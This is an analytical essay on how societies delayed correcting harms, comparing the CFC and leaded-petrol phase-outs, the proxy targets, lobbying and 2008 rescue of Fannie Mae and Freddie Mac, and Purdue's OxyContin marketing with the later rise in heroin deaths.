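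In May 1985 scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station at Halley Bay had fallen by more than a third. No model had predicted this "ozone hole". In September 1986 DuPont said it would support international limits on CFCs, and that substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century and gave developing countries ten more years.

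DuPont still resisted giving up CFCs completely. In early 1988 three US senators reminded the company of its 1975 promise. Its chairman, Richard Heckert, replied on 4 March that the evidence did not show a need for dramatic cuts. Eleven days later a large review organised by NASA reported that ozone was declining over the northern hemisphere too, and on 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Later amendments to the Protocol turned the cut into a full phase-out, which took effect in 1996 for industrial countries and 2010 for developing ones, with a few exemptions.

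The cost turned out lower than predicted. The economist Hart Hodges collected the estimates in *Falling Prices* (1997), a paper for the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning research organisation in Washington. He chose his examples to show that industries exaggerate such costs. In 1988 the EPA expected a 50% cut in CFCs to cost $3.55 per kilogram. By 1993 the plan was to eliminate them entirely by 1996, yet the EPA's estimate had fallen to $2.45. Carmakers had warned that air conditioning without CFCs would add $650 to $1,200 to the price of a car, but Hodges put the actual increase at $40 to $400.

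Early forecasters assumed that each use of CFCs would need a replacement chemical. Electronics companies, which had used CFCs to clean circuit boards, found that they could wash the boards with water or use solder that left nothing to clean. Nobody had much reason to look for such methods until the treaty set a deadline.

Fears about the cost of replacing lead were also exaggerated. In the 1950s an industry-linked research foundation claimed that replacing it would be prohibitively expensive. When the World Bank recommended a worldwide phase-out in 1996, it estimated that health care savings would be more than ten times the cost of switching.

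### Why lead took longer

The gap between warning and correction depends on which dates one counts.

| | Leaded petrol | CFCs |
|---|---|---|
| First credible warning | 1922 | 1974 |
| First US national limit | 1973, after 51 years | 1978, after 4 years |
| International treaty | none | 1987, after 13 years |
| End of ordinary use or production in the US | 1996, after 74 years | 1996, after 22 years |
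| End worldwide, with some exemptions | 2021, after 99 years | 2010, after 36 years |

The count for lead starts with the warnings of 1922 because starting with Patterson's article in 1965 would hide the delay caused by the industry's control of research. That control is part of the reason Patterson's evidence came so late. Counted from 1965, the first national limit took 8 years, which is not very different from CFCs. Both the 1922 warnings and Molina and Rowland's warning about CFCs were predictions without measured damage, but independent scientists were able to test the CFC warning sooner.

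Stronger science explains some of why CFCs were corrected faster than leaded petrol, but less than one might expect. When governments signed the Montreal Protocol, scientists had not yet established what caused the ozone hole, and aircraft were taking the decisive measurements over Antarctica that same month. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the negotiators had deliberately left the hole out of their reasoning because nobody could yet explain it. For lead, the court in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* did not require proof of actual harm either. In both cases governments acted before the evidence was complete, and how long they waited depended heavily on who had the burden of proof and what they had to prove.

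Catalytic converters explain much of the timing in the United States. *The Secret History of Lead* (Type Investigations, 2000), Kitman's full article, overstates their role by giving them as the reason the country removed lead at all. Converters gave carmakers a reason to want unleaded petrol on sale and created a market for it, but drivers of older cars could have kept buying leaded petrol until those cars wore out. Concern about health led the EPA to restrict that remaining leaded petrol, including through the deep cut of 1985.

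Trade measures mainly help explain what happened outside the United States. The Montreal Protocol restricts trade in CFCs between its members and countries that stay out, so a country that refused to join risked losing suppliers and customers. Members also later set up a fund to help poorer countries with their costs. Leaded petrol had no similar restrictions or fund, which is one reason 117 countries still used it in 2002. The restrictions can't explain why DuPont changed its position in 1986, because the treaty didn't exist yet.

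The threat of regulation, combined with the prospect of selling substitutes, best explains DuPont's behaviour. CFCs made up only about 2% of its revenue. The most promising substitutes needed expensive research and complicated factories, so only a few large companies could make them, and they would sell for several times the price of CFCs. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argue in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that DuPont saw regulation as a way to create a profitable market. But the company had known about possible substitutes in the 1970s and shelved them, so the prospect of profit was not enough without the threat of regulation. In 1986 it also faced an environmental group's lawsuit that might force the EPA to impose limits on American firms alone, whereas a treaty would bind its European competitors too.

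The history of leaded petrol supports this, because companies changed sides when their interests changed. Substitutes known before 1923 made little difference for half a century, because the owners of the patents on the lead additive would have lost by switching. GM stopped needing lead once it had sold its share of Ethyl and invested in converters. Many refiners defended the rules once they had paid to meet them. Ethyl, whose main business was the additive, fought the rules in court. A substitute reduces the public's cost of correction no matter who sells it, but it weakens opposition only if influential companies can profit from it or at least do without the old product.

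Letting the same companies supply the replacement also had a drawback. The hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) that DuPont and others sold in place of CFCs contain no chlorine and do not deplete the ozone layer, but many of them are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments had judged the substitutes mainly by their effect on ozone, which was another incomplete measure. In 2016, at a meeting in Kigali, they amended the Montreal Protocol again to phase down HFCs.

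## Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac: mortgage companies that were too big to fail

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are American companies that buy home loans from banks and other lenders, which can then lend the money again. Congress created Fannie Mae in 1938 as a government corporation, turned it into a shareholder-owned company in 1968, and set up Freddie Mac in 1970. Both had a public purpose, to keep mortgage money flowing to every part of the country, and a duty to make money for their shareholders. Economists call such companies government-sponsored enterprises, or GSEs. The danger they posed was financial and grew with their size, whereas lead and CFCs did physical damage that buyers could not see.

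The companies have two businesses. In the guarantee business, they bundle thousands of mortgages into a pool, sell shares of the pool to investors as mortgage-backed securities, and promise to pay the investors if homeowners default. In return they keep a yearly fee, which averaged about 0.2% of the loans in the early 2000s. In the portfolio business, they borrow by selling bonds, use the money to buy mortgages, and keep the difference between the interest they receive and the interest they pay.

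That difference was 0.9 percentage points at Fannie Mae in 1999, according to *Federal Subsidies and the Housing GSEs*, a 2001 study by Lucas and Phaup for the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which advises Congress. Fannie Mae had only about $3 of shareholders' money for every $100 of assets, so this modest margin produced large profits. Its annual return on shareholders' equity averaged 24% from 1995 to 2000.

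The public gained too. A local savings bank can lend only what its depositors bring in unless it sells its mortgages, which lets it draw on investors anywhere. Lucas and Phaup credit the two companies with showing that local mortgage markets could join a single national system. The companies also kept buying loans in regions with struggling economies, such as Texas in the late 1980s and New England in the mid-1990s.

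### Earnings, market share and quotas

Shareholders and managers judged the companies by earnings growth and market share. In the 1990s, the government's housing department added a third measure by setting quotas for loans to households with low and moderate incomes. As a share of the homes the companies financed, the main quota rose from 40% in 1996 to 50% in 2001 and 56% in 2008. All three measures were proxies. A company can raise its earnings by taking more risk, and a loan counts towards a quota whether or not the household can repay it.

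In May 1999 Fannie Mae's new chief executive, Franklin Raines, committed the company to doubling its earnings per share from $3.23 in 1998 to $6.46 in 2003. The *Report of the Special Examination of Fannie Mae* (2006), by the companies' regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), describes the target and its effects. Earnings per share had to grow by 14.9% a year, compared with 11.5% over the previous five years. All employees received share options that depended on meeting the target. The head of internal audit, whose job was to check the accounts, told his staff that 6.46 must be "branded in your brains". Job descriptions for the four most senior executives listed earnings per share first, ahead of affordable housing and financial safety.

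Managers planned to guarantee a larger share of the country's mortgages, partly by moving into subprime loans, which go to borrowers with weak credit records. They also planned to expand the portfolio quickly and to report smooth growth, so that investors would think the company was safe. Lucas and Phaup thought the portfolio might help the mortgage market, but found it unclear whether the extra help was worth the cost.

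Fannie Mae had already begun to adjust the earnings figure that determined its executives' bonuses. In late 1998 interest rates fell, many homeowners repaid their loans early, and accounting rules required the company to record a $440 million expense. It recorded $240 million, brought forward an accounting change worth $109 million from the following year, and made a last adjustment from a reserve. Reported earnings were $3.23 a share, exactly the amount executives needed to receive their maximum bonuses. OFHEO estimated that improper accounting had overstated Fannie Mae's income and capital by $10.6 billion. Raines received $90 million from 1998 to 2003, of which more than $52 million depended directly on earnings targets.

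In May 2006 Fannie Mae agreed to pay $400 million in penalties (OFHEO, 2006). But OFHEO was not a neutral observer, because Fannie Mae had spent years trying to weaken it. In 2012 a federal judge dismissed shareholders' fraud claims against Raines after finding no evidence that he intended to deceive investors. The evidence for the target and its influence on the company comes from the company's own pay plans and memos, so it does not depend on his intentions.

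### How much of the subsidy reached borrowers

Investors accepted lower interest from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac than from similar private companies because they expected the government to repay them if the companies could not. No law required this, and each prospectus stated that the government did not guarantee the securities. But each company had a $2.25 billion credit line at the Treasury, paid no state or local income tax, and did not have to register its securities with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Investors concluded from these privileges that the government would not abandon the companies. Economists call this perceived backing an implicit guarantee.

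To estimate its value, Lucas and Phaup compared Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's borrowing costs with those of 70 large financial firms that had AA or A credit ratings. Fannie and Freddie paid 0.47 percentage points less on long-term debt and an estimated 0.15 points less on short-term debt. Long-term debt made up about 80% of the total, so the average advantage was 0.41 points. Lucas and Phaup applied this to the debt behind each year's new mortgages, over an expected life of seven years, then added the value of the guarantees on mortgage-backed securities and of the exemptions.

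To estimate the benefit to borrowers, they compared mortgages small enough for the companies to buy (up to $275,000 in 2001) with larger "jumbo" mortgages. They concluded that the subsidy lowered mortgage rates by 0.25 percentage points, which would save someone with a $100,000 loan $250 in the first year.

Passmore, an economist at the Federal Reserve, reached a less favourable result in *The GSE Implicit Subsidy and the Value of Government Ambiguity* (2005). To estimate what the arrangement was worth to shareholders if it continued, he projected the extra earnings it would bring and discounted them to a present value.

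| | Lucas and Phaup | Passmore |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage when borrowing | 0.41 percentage points | 0.40 percentage points |
| Reduction in mortgage rates | 0.25 points | 0.07 points |
| What the total covers | one year's new business | current and future business |
| Total subsidy | $10.6 billion in 2000 | $122 to $182 billion |
| Share the companies or their shareholders kept | 37% | about 53%, after tax |

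The two totals differ mostly because they measure different things. The disagreement about mortgage rates is more serious. Lucas and Phaup attributed almost the whole gap in rates between jumbo and smaller loans to the subsidy. Passmore used a statistical analysis he had done with two colleagues, which attributed only part of the gap to the companies. His estimate is imprecise, with a standard deviation about half its size.

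Borrowers received more of the subsidy than a fall of 0.07 percentage points suggests, because it applied to about $2.9 trillion of mortgages, while the companies had $1.4 trillion of debt. On Passmore's starting figures, borrowers gained about $1.9 billion a year and the companies saved about $5.6 billion in interest.

The companies disputed this kind of calculation and paid for several critical studies. They argued, fairly, that investors liked their bonds partly because the companies managed their borrowing efficiently, but the large firms in the comparison did this too. Raines also objected that the CBO had counted some benefits before tax, and CBO (2001) replied that it did all such calculations that way. The CBO's director, Crippen (2001), accepted that there were legitimate points of contention but called much of the criticism misleading. Passmore also found a flaw in the CBO's method,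 which had valued the advantage on mortgage-backed securities at about 0.3 percentage points, more than the whole fee the companies charged for guaranteeing them.

Borrowers may have gained less than either estimate implies. Lucas and Phaup note that buyers with cheaper mortgages can bid more for houses, which would pass some of the benefit to sellers. Passmore concluded that the arrangement did not seem to increase home ownership.

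Congress never voted on the size of the subsidy, which grew whenever the companies borrowed more. Their combined debt rose from $251 billion in 1993 to $1.07 trillion in 2000. CBO's *Updated Estimates of the Subsidies to the Housing GSEs* put the total subsidy for 2003 at $23 billion, up from $13.6 billion in 2000. Both figures include subsidies to the Federal Home Loan Banks, smaller lenders' cooperatives with similar privileges. Passmore attributed between 44% and 89% of the two companies' stock market value to the implicit guarantee, so their shareholders had a lot to lose from reform.

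### How profit became political protection

DuPont could afford to give up CFCs because they were a small part of its business. But Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had only one major line of business, and they began defending it long before anything went wrong.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had an early success in 1992, when Congress created their regulator, OFHEO. The companies paid for the agency through a levy, but it could spend the money only if Congress approved its budget each year, which banking regulators did not need. In January 2000 a Fannie Mae lobbyist listed "keeping OFHEO in the appropriations process" among his requests to Raines. According to OFHEO, Fannie Mae wanted the agency so short of money and expertise that it would have to rely on the company for information and advice. Daniel Mudd, who later succeeded Raines, wrote of those years in a memo of November 2004 that "we always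 won, we took no prisoners".

The two companies spent more than $164 million on lobbying between 1999 and 2008, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the 2008 crisis. Fannie Mae also hired former senior government officials. Raines had been the White House budget director, and his vice chair, Jamie Gorelick, had been deputy attorney general. From 1994 the company opened "partnership offices" in more than 50 cities, where staff worked with mayors and charities on affordable housing. Some of this work helped local people. It also gave members of Congress projects to announce in their districts and a reason to think well of Fannie Mae.

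When OFHEO began its special examination in 2003, Fannie Mae's executives told their lobbyists to use their contacts among congressional staff against it. The lobbyists tried to get Congress to request an official investigation into how OFHEO was conducting the examination. They also tried to insert language into a spending bill that would cut the agency's budget until its director, Armando Falcon, was gone. Carpenter and Moss's test for regulatory capture requires evidence that an industry meant to weaken regulation, and much of that evidence here comes from the company's own papers.

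Reform failed in 2005 for several reasons. The House of Representatives passed a bill by 331 votes to 90, but the White House opposed it as too weak. A Senate committee had already approved a stricter bill, which would have limited the companies' portfolios. Every Democrat on the committee voted against it, and the Senate's Republican leaders never brought it to a floor vote. The Associated Press reported three years later that Freddie Mac had paid a consulting firm $2 million to stir up opposition in the home states of Republican senators.

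Some opponents of the bill sincerely feared that it would make mortgages more expensive, and the companies had spent years encouraging that belief. In November 2006 OFHEO called its regulatory framework "relatively weak" and wrote that reducing the risks would require legislation. Congress passed that legislation in July 2008, less than six weeks before the companies failed, and replaced OFHEO with a stronger regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA).

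### Why lenders did not believe the disclaimer

A government would like lenders to believe that it will let a failing company collapse, because they would then charge risky companies more. But when a company is about to fail, ministers must weigh the damage from a collapse against the cost of a rescue, and an earlier promise not to step in changes neither. If a collapse would be worse, they will probably break the promise, and lenders can work this out in advance.

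Suppose a mortgage company has a 2% chance of failing in any year, and its lenders would lose a fifth of their money if it failed without help. They will want an extra 0.4% a year in interest to cover the risk. Suppose also that the damage its collapse would do to others rises with the square of its debt, because the failure of a large company can bring down other firms that owe each other money. The numbers below are invented.

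| Company's debt | Cost of covering lenders' losses | Damage to others from a collapse | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $20 billion | $4 billion | let it fail |
| $500 billion | $100 billion | $100 billion | no difference |
| $1,000 billion | $200 billion | $400 billion | rescue it |

If lenders think the largest company has a 90% chance of rescue, they will charge it 0.04% for the risk instead of 0.4%. That saves it $3.6 billion a year. It can use some of this to outbid smaller rivals for mortgages. As it grows, its collapse would do more damage, so lenders become even more confident of a rescue.

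The prospect of a rescue also weakens the usual penalty for recklessness, which is higher borrowing costs. If the company doubled its chance of failure to 4%, lenders who expected no rescue would charge it $4 billion more a year, while lenders who put the chance of rescue at 90% would charge only $0.4 billion more.

O'Hara and Shaw (1990), in *Deposit Insurance and Wealth Effects*, tested part of this theory on banks. Regulators had rescued Continental Illinois, a large Chicago bank, in May 1984. That September the Comptroller of the Currency, who regulates national banks, told Congress that some banks were too big to fail and that all their depositors would be fully protected. O'Hara and Shaw used an event study to compare banks' share prices around the time of this announcement with the prices that movements in the wider market would predict. Shares in the banks considered too big to fail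 rose by about 1.3% more than expected, while shares in other banks fell. The effect varied with a bank's size and solvency.

Investors also responded to the *Wall Street Journal*'s account of the policy, which differed from what the Comptroller had intended. Like Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, banks therefore gained or lost value depending on what investors believed the government would do. The study covers one announcement and a few favoured banks, and share prices measure the gain to shareholders rather than the interest lenders charge. But the fall in other banks' shares is hard to explain unless investors expected the guarantee to put those banks at a disadvantage.

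The government could not let Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac collapse because they were too big to fail, but that doesn't explain why Congress failed to make them hold more capital while they were healthy. Passmore estimated that even removing their whole advantage would have raised mortgage rates by only about 0.07 percentage points. Correcting the problem then would have cost the public little, and the main obstacle was political.

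### The takeover of 2008

American house prices began to fall in 2006, and more homeowners defaulted. At the end of 2007 the companies had about $1 of capital for every $75 of mortgages they owned or guaranteed, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. In July 2008 Congress gave the Treasury power to lend to the companies or invest in them, in whatever amounts it thought necessary. The Treasury Secretary, Henry Paulson, compared this power to a bazooka that he might not have to take out if people knew he had it, but he had to use the power within two months.

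On 6 September 2008 the companies' regulator, the FHFA, placed both in conservatorship, which meant that it took control of them and ran them. At the time, they owned or guaranteed more than $5 trillion of mortgages, nearly half of the national total. The Treasury promised to cover their losses and received preferred shares and the right to buy 79.9% of their ordinary shares for almost nothing. Ordinary shareholders lost nearly all of their investment, and both chief executives lost their jobs. Holders of the companies' bonds and guaranteed securities received every payment on time, as they had always expected.

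The companies eventually drew about $191 billion from the Treasury and paid it about $301 billion in dividends. This surplus doesn't show that the rescue was free for taxpayers, because the Treasury had agreed to bear losses of unknown size when no private investor would.

The takeover corrected some of the problems. The Treasury made the companies shrink their portfolios every year, and nobody was pursuing the earnings target of $6.46 a share any more. But private lenders had left the mortgage market, so the country needed the companies' guarantees more than before. In the years just after the crisis, the two companies and other federal agencies backed about nine in ten new mortgages.

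### Whether they caused the crisis

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission split on this question in January 2011. Its six-member majority, all Democratic appointees, concluded that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac contributed to the crisis but were not a primary cause. In 2005 and 2006, private firms turned a third more mortgages into securities than the two companies did. The majority found that the companies followed Wall Street into risky loans, lowering their standards to win back market share, satisfy investors and keep executive pay high, and that the housing quotas played only a marginal part.

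Peter Wallison, a Republican appointee from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, wrote a dissent that blamed government housing policy for the crisis. He counted 27 million subprime and other risky mortgages in mid-2008, half of all mortgages in the country. He attributed about 19 million of them to federal agencies, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and lenders subject to government requirements. He argued that the crisis would not have happened without this policy.

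Much of the dispute is about which loans count as risky. Wallison's figures came from Edward Pinto, a former chief credit officer at Fannie Mae, who counted every loan to a borrower with a credit score below 660 as risky. The majority looked at how such loans performed and found a large difference within Pinto's category. At the end of 2008, 6.2% of those that Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac had bought or guaranteed were seriously in arrears, compared with 28.3% of those in private securities.

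The three remaining Republican appointees also rejected Wallison's explanation. In a separate dissent, they pointed out that several European countries had housing bubbles too, which American housing quotas cannot explain. Still, being "not a primary cause" does not clear the companies of blame. They lost more than $100 billion in 2008 alone, and they had so little capital because they had fought attempts to make them hold more.

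If the majority was right about the quotas, the most damaging proxies were the ones shareholders and managers chose. In June 2005 Fannie Mae was losing market share to lenders with lower standards, and its executives debated whether to keep their own standards or "meet the market" by taking riskier loans. Over the next two years the company bought many more of them.

### Eighteen years in conservatorship

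The government meant the conservatorships to be temporary, but both companies were still in them in late 2026. The companies underpin about 70% of American home loans, according to KIOS's *Privatizing Fannie Mae is risky* (2026). Congress and earlier administrations put off returning them to private owners because they disagreed about how and feared that a mistake would damage the housing market.

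In 2025 the Trump administration considered selling 5% to 15% of Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's stock, which could have raised about $30 billion. By February 2026 the FHFA's director, Bill Pulte, was telling a television interviewer that "we don't have to do that" (Murray, 2026, *Federal Housing Chief Signals Administration May Skip Fannie, Freddie IPOs*). In June President Trump also made Pulte acting director of national intelligence. Bloomberg's *Trump Says US Still Weighing Share Sale for Fannie, Freddie* (2026) quotes Trump saying that a sale was "not a rush". By November the effort had collapsed, according to Pascus (2026, *How the push to privatization fell apart*).

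The government's guarantee is a large part of what makes the conservatorships hard to end. Delouya (2026), in *Trump administration’s plan to spin off mortgage giants Fannie and Freddie*, reports that many experts expect investors to demand higher returns if the companies leave government control without an explicit promise of support. Mortgage rates would probably rise as a result. The government could sell the companies such a promise, but they might pass the fee on to borrowers too. The administration that ended the conservatorships would take the blame for any rise in rates, while a later one might get the credit for a safer system.

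Leaving the companies as they are is also convenient because the federal budget does not show the full cost of the risk that taxpayers bear. CBO's *Accounting for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in the Federal Budget* explains that the White House budget office treats the companies as nongovernmental, although the government controls them. The office records only the cash that passes between them and the Treasury.

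### Whether new rules solved the problem for banks

Governments also rescued many large banks in 2008, and afterwards they tried to make their promise not to do so again more credible. Regulators required large banks to hold more capital and to write plans for their own failure. New resolution laws allow the authorities to take over a failing bank, impose its losses on shareholders and bondholders, and keep its essential services running. In the invented example, if resolution reduced the damage caused by the largest company's collapse from $400 billion to $150 billion, making lenders bear their losses would be cheaper than a $200 billion rescue. Lenders would then have reason to charge for the risk again.

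The Financial Stability Board, which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the major economies, evaluated these reforms in 2021. It found that large banks had much more capital and that the benefits of the reforms outweighed their costs. The funding advantage of the largest banks had shrunk since the crisis but had not disappeared, so investors still expected some help for them. Barth and Prabha, economists who studied how American authorities deal with failing banks, noted that the biggest banks had grown much bigger since their rescue.

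Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets, failed in March 2023 after depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day. More than 90% of its deposits were above the federal insurance limit. Regulators had not classed it as a bank whose failure would endanger the financial system, but two days after it failed they decided that its failure did. They protected every depositor there and at Signature Bank, which had also failed. They did not protect shareholders or bondholders, and a levy on other banks covered the cost. Silicon Valley Bank's chief executive, Greg Becker, had asked Congress in 2015 to exempt banks like his from the strictest rules, and a 2018 law did much of what he wanted.

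Credit Suisse was a better test, because it was one of about 30 banks that the new rules were mainly meant for. When it nearly failed the same month, the Swiss authorities had a resolution plan ready but did not use it. They arranged for its larger rival, UBS, to buy it, and offered emergency loans and a guarantee against some of the losses. Shareholders lost most of their money, and the authorities cancelled about 16 billion francs of the bank's riskiest bonds, though a Swiss court ruled in 2025 that they had no right to do so. The finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, said that following the plan would probably have caused an international financial crisis.

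UBS repaid the emergency loans and gave up the guarantee within months, so Swiss taxpayers lost nothing. But Switzerland now has one very large bank instead of two, with assets about twice the country's annual output. In June 2025 the government proposed that UBS hold about $26 billion more capital, and UBS objected that this was excessive.

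## OxyContin: when withdrawing a product harms those who depend on it

OxyContin is a prescription painkiller that the American company Purdue Pharma launched in January 1996. Its active ingredient is oxycodone, an opioid, which acts on the body much as morphine does. It relieved severe pain for many people but also became one of the drugs Americans most often misused. More than 900,000 deaths in the United States since 1999 have involved opioid overdoses, according to WTOP News' *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma’s settlement, by the numbers* (2026). Prescription drugs drove the deaths at first, then heroin, and most recently fentanyl, a much stronger synthetic opioid.

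When governments rescued Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the large banks, they wanted to protect people who would have suffered from a sudden collapse. Regulators and doctors who tried to reduce opioid use faced a similar difficulty, but the people most endangered by a sudden change were often those the drug had already harmed. Someone who takes opioids for months usually becomes physically dependent, so the body adapts to the drug and stopping causes withdrawal. Addiction means taking a drug compulsively despite the damage it does, and many patients are dependent without being addicted.

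### Undertreated pain and how hospitals measured it

Before the 1990s, doctors mostly kept opioids for cancer and for short-term pain, such as pain after surgery. Many physicians came to think that this left people with chronic pain to suffer needlessly. *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (Evans, Lieber and Power, 2018) describes how the profession changed its mind. In 1995 the president of the American Pain Society proposed treating pain as the "fifth vital sign", alongside temperature, pulse, breathing and blood pressure. In 2001 the organisation that accredits most American hospitals introduced standards encouraging them to measure pain on a scale. From 2006 the government's Medicare programme surveyed patients after they left hospital, and three of the 32 questions were about whether staff had controlled their pain.

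A pain score is a reasonable proxy because only the patient can feel the pain. But it measures how the patient feels that day, not whether they can go back to work or will be able to stop taking the drug. An opioid can lower the score within an hour, while exercise or physiotherapy may take weeks. The hospital has usually recorded the score before the patient becomes dependent.

OxyContin did well by this measure. It released oxycodone slowly over 12 hours, which made pain easier to manage than with earlier drugs that wore off sooner. This was an improvement for people with cancer or serious injuries. The long-term benefit for people with chronic pain is much less certain, and *Comparative Effectiveness of Opioid Tapering or Abrupt Discontinuation vs No Dosage Change*, a 2022 study of patients on long-term opioids, describes the supporting evidence as lacking. Relief in the first weeks may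 have persuaded doctors and patients that the treatment was working, although nobody had shown that it would still work a year later.

American opioid prescriptions rose from 76 million in 1991 to 211 million in 2011. Critics, including the campaign group Physicians for Responsible Opioid Prescribing, argued that the accreditation standards and the Medicare survey pushed hospitals towards dangerous prescribing. Medicare agreed to drop the pain questions in November 2016. It is hard to tell how much the scores contributed, because medical opinion, state law and drug marketing were changing at the same time, and Evans and colleagues say the effect of each change is unclear.

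### How sales became influence

Purdue's own proxy was the number of prescriptions it sold. *Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts* (Alpert, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that revenue from OxyContin rose from $48 million in 1996 to $1.1 billion in 2000 and $3.1 billion in 2010. The company doubled its sales force between 1996 and 2001. It ranked doctors by how much they had already prescribed and sent its representatives mainly to the top 10 to 30%. This ranking couldn't distinguish a careful specialist with many patients in pain from a doctor who prescribed to almost anyone. It also reinforced itself, because doctors who prescribed more after a visit received more visits.

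The product label, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in 1995, helped Purdue sell the drug. It stated that the slow release of oxycodone "is believed to reduce the abuse liability of a drug". The statement cited no measurement, but sales representatives could present it as the government's view. Purdue's marketing also relied on a 1980 letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, about 100 words long, which reported only four well-documented cases of addiction among 11,882 patients who had received opioids. Those patients were in hospital, so the letter provided little evidence about people who would take the drug at home for months. In 2001 the FDA made Purdue remove the claim about abuse and state that no data could establish the true rate of addiction.

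Purdue spent some of the revenue on shaping what doctors learned about pain. The General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, reported in 2003 that Purdue had funded more than 20,000 educational programmes on pain since the launch. Purdue also gave money to the American Pain Society and other groups that favoured wider use of opioids. These groups had medical reasons for their views, and some had held them before OxyContin existed. Purdue's money gave them a larger audience, much as Ethyl's money had for Robert Kehoe's theory of lead.

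The FDA official who had supervised the review of OxyContin later took a job at Purdue, but this alone is weak evidence of regulatory capture because the job came after the approval. The evidence about state regulation is more direct. Alpert and colleagues found that Purdue's 1999 budget set aside $750,000 for a programme to affect opioid prescribing rules in states with strict paperwork. They interpret this as funding for lobbying to repeal those rules.

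### What Purdue admitted and what others allege

In 2007 an affiliate of Purdue pleaded guilty to marketing OxyContin fraudulently. It admitted promoting the drug "with the intent to defraud and mislead" as less addictive and less prone to abuse than other painkillers, and the company paid about $600 million. Three executives pleaded guilty to lesser charges. Purdue itself pleaded guilty in 2020. Finance News Network's *Purdue Pharma Re-emerges as Nonprofit Entity* lists misleading regulators and paying kickbacks to doctors among the conduct the company's pleas covered.

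States and cities accused Purdue of much more. Massachusetts alleged in 2018 that the company knew its sales visits were pushing patients towards higher doses. Several states also sued members of the Sackler family, who owned the company, accusing them of directing the deception. Family members have denied wrongdoing. Federal prosecutors charged no individuals in the investigation that led to the second plea.

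The guilty pleas do not establish how many deaths Purdue caused. One of its lawyers blamed the epidemic on doctors who wrote improper prescriptions and people who supplied drugs illegally. The company settled with the states, so no trial decided the question. The best evidence comes from economists.

### Five states that used special prescription forms

Purdue launched OxyContin nationwide while attitudes to pain were changing, so comparing deaths before and after 1996 can't separate the drug's effect from that of the changing attitudes. Alpert and colleagues found a way to separate them in company documents that courts had recently unsealed. In 1996, California, Idaho, Illinois, New York and Texas required doctors to prescribe strong opioids on official forms, with one copy each for the doctor, the pharmacy and the state. Doctors disliked the extra work and the thought of officials checking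 their decisions. Purdue's focus groups in 1995 suggested that few doctors in such states would prescribe OxyContin, and the focus group researchers advised the company to promote it only in other states.

The economists used a method called difference-in-differences, comparing the change in overdose deaths in these five states with the change in the other states. Subtracting one change from the other removes lasting differences between the two groups and any national trend that affects both equally. The method assumes that deaths in the two groups would have followed parallel paths without OxyContin. That is plausible here because the trends were similar before 1996, when the five states had the higher death rate.

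By 2000, the supply of OxyContin per person was more than 2.5 times as high in states without the forms. Deaths there rose much faster too:

| Period | Extra overdose deaths per 100,000 people each year in states without the forms | Increase over the expected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2000 | 1.3 | 31% |
| 2001–2010 | 4.5 | 68% |
| 2011–2017 | 7.8 | 76% |

The expected rate is the economists' estimate of the rate those states would have had if they had used the forms in 1996. Over the whole period, the states would have had 34% fewer overdose deaths and 45% fewer opioid overdose deaths. Alpert and colleagues also calculate, as a rough extrapolation, that OxyContin's introduction explains 79% of the national rise in overdose deaths since 1996.

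Several checks make coincidence unlikely. The supply of hydrocodone, another opioid that the forms mostly did not cover, was nearly identical in the two groups of states. Suicides and deaths from alcohol-related liver disease did not follow the same pattern, as they might have if economic despair were the main cause. The economists also tried every other set of five states and found none in which overdose deaths grew so slowly in all three periods.

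It is less certain whether marketing or the forms themselves made the difference. Michigan and Indiana had abolished similar forms in 1994, and their overdose deaths later rose much as they did in states that had never used any. Alpert and colleagues conclude that the five states had lasting protection mainly because they received less marketing. Two states are limited evidence for that conclusion, and the researchers had no figures for Purdue's early marketing in each state. They did find that between 2013 and 2016, drug-company payments to doctors for promoting OxyContin were 44 to 71% higher per person in states without the forms.

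All five states had dropped the forms by 2004, but their death rates stayed comparatively low. The inconvenience of the forms when OxyContin launched seems to have stopped a large market from developing, and no later measure had nearly as much effect. But the forms probably also denied some patients relief. In 2001 only about 58% of Californian doctors requested them, so the rest could not prescribe the strongest opioids. Alpert and colleagues do not estimate how much pain OxyContin relieved, so their study cannot show whether the forms' benefits outweighed the harm to patients.

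### The new tablets of 2010 and the rise in heroin deaths

In August 2010 Purdue stopped shipping the original OxyContin tablets and replaced them with a version that was harder to misuse. The new version worked as before for patients who took it as prescribed, and the price stayed the same. In national surveys, misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40% over the next four years. Heroin deaths, which had changed little for a decade, rose from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people between 2010 and 2014.

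In *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (2018), Alpert, Powell and Pacula tested whether the new tablets had caused the increase in heroin deaths. If they had, heroin deaths should have risen most where OxyContin misuse had been most common, because the change affected more people there. Heroin deaths had followed almost the same path in states with high and low rates of misuse before 2010, but began to diverge in the year after the change. For each percentage point by which the new tablets reduced misuse, a state had about 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people. On this estimate, the new tablets may explain as much as 80% of the national increase in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013.

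Evans and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with monthly data. They used a statistical test to find the month in which the trend in heroin deaths most likely changed, which was the month after the new tablets arrived. Heroin deaths increased most in states that had both high oxycodone use and an established heroin market, as we would expect if people were switching from oxycodone to heroin.

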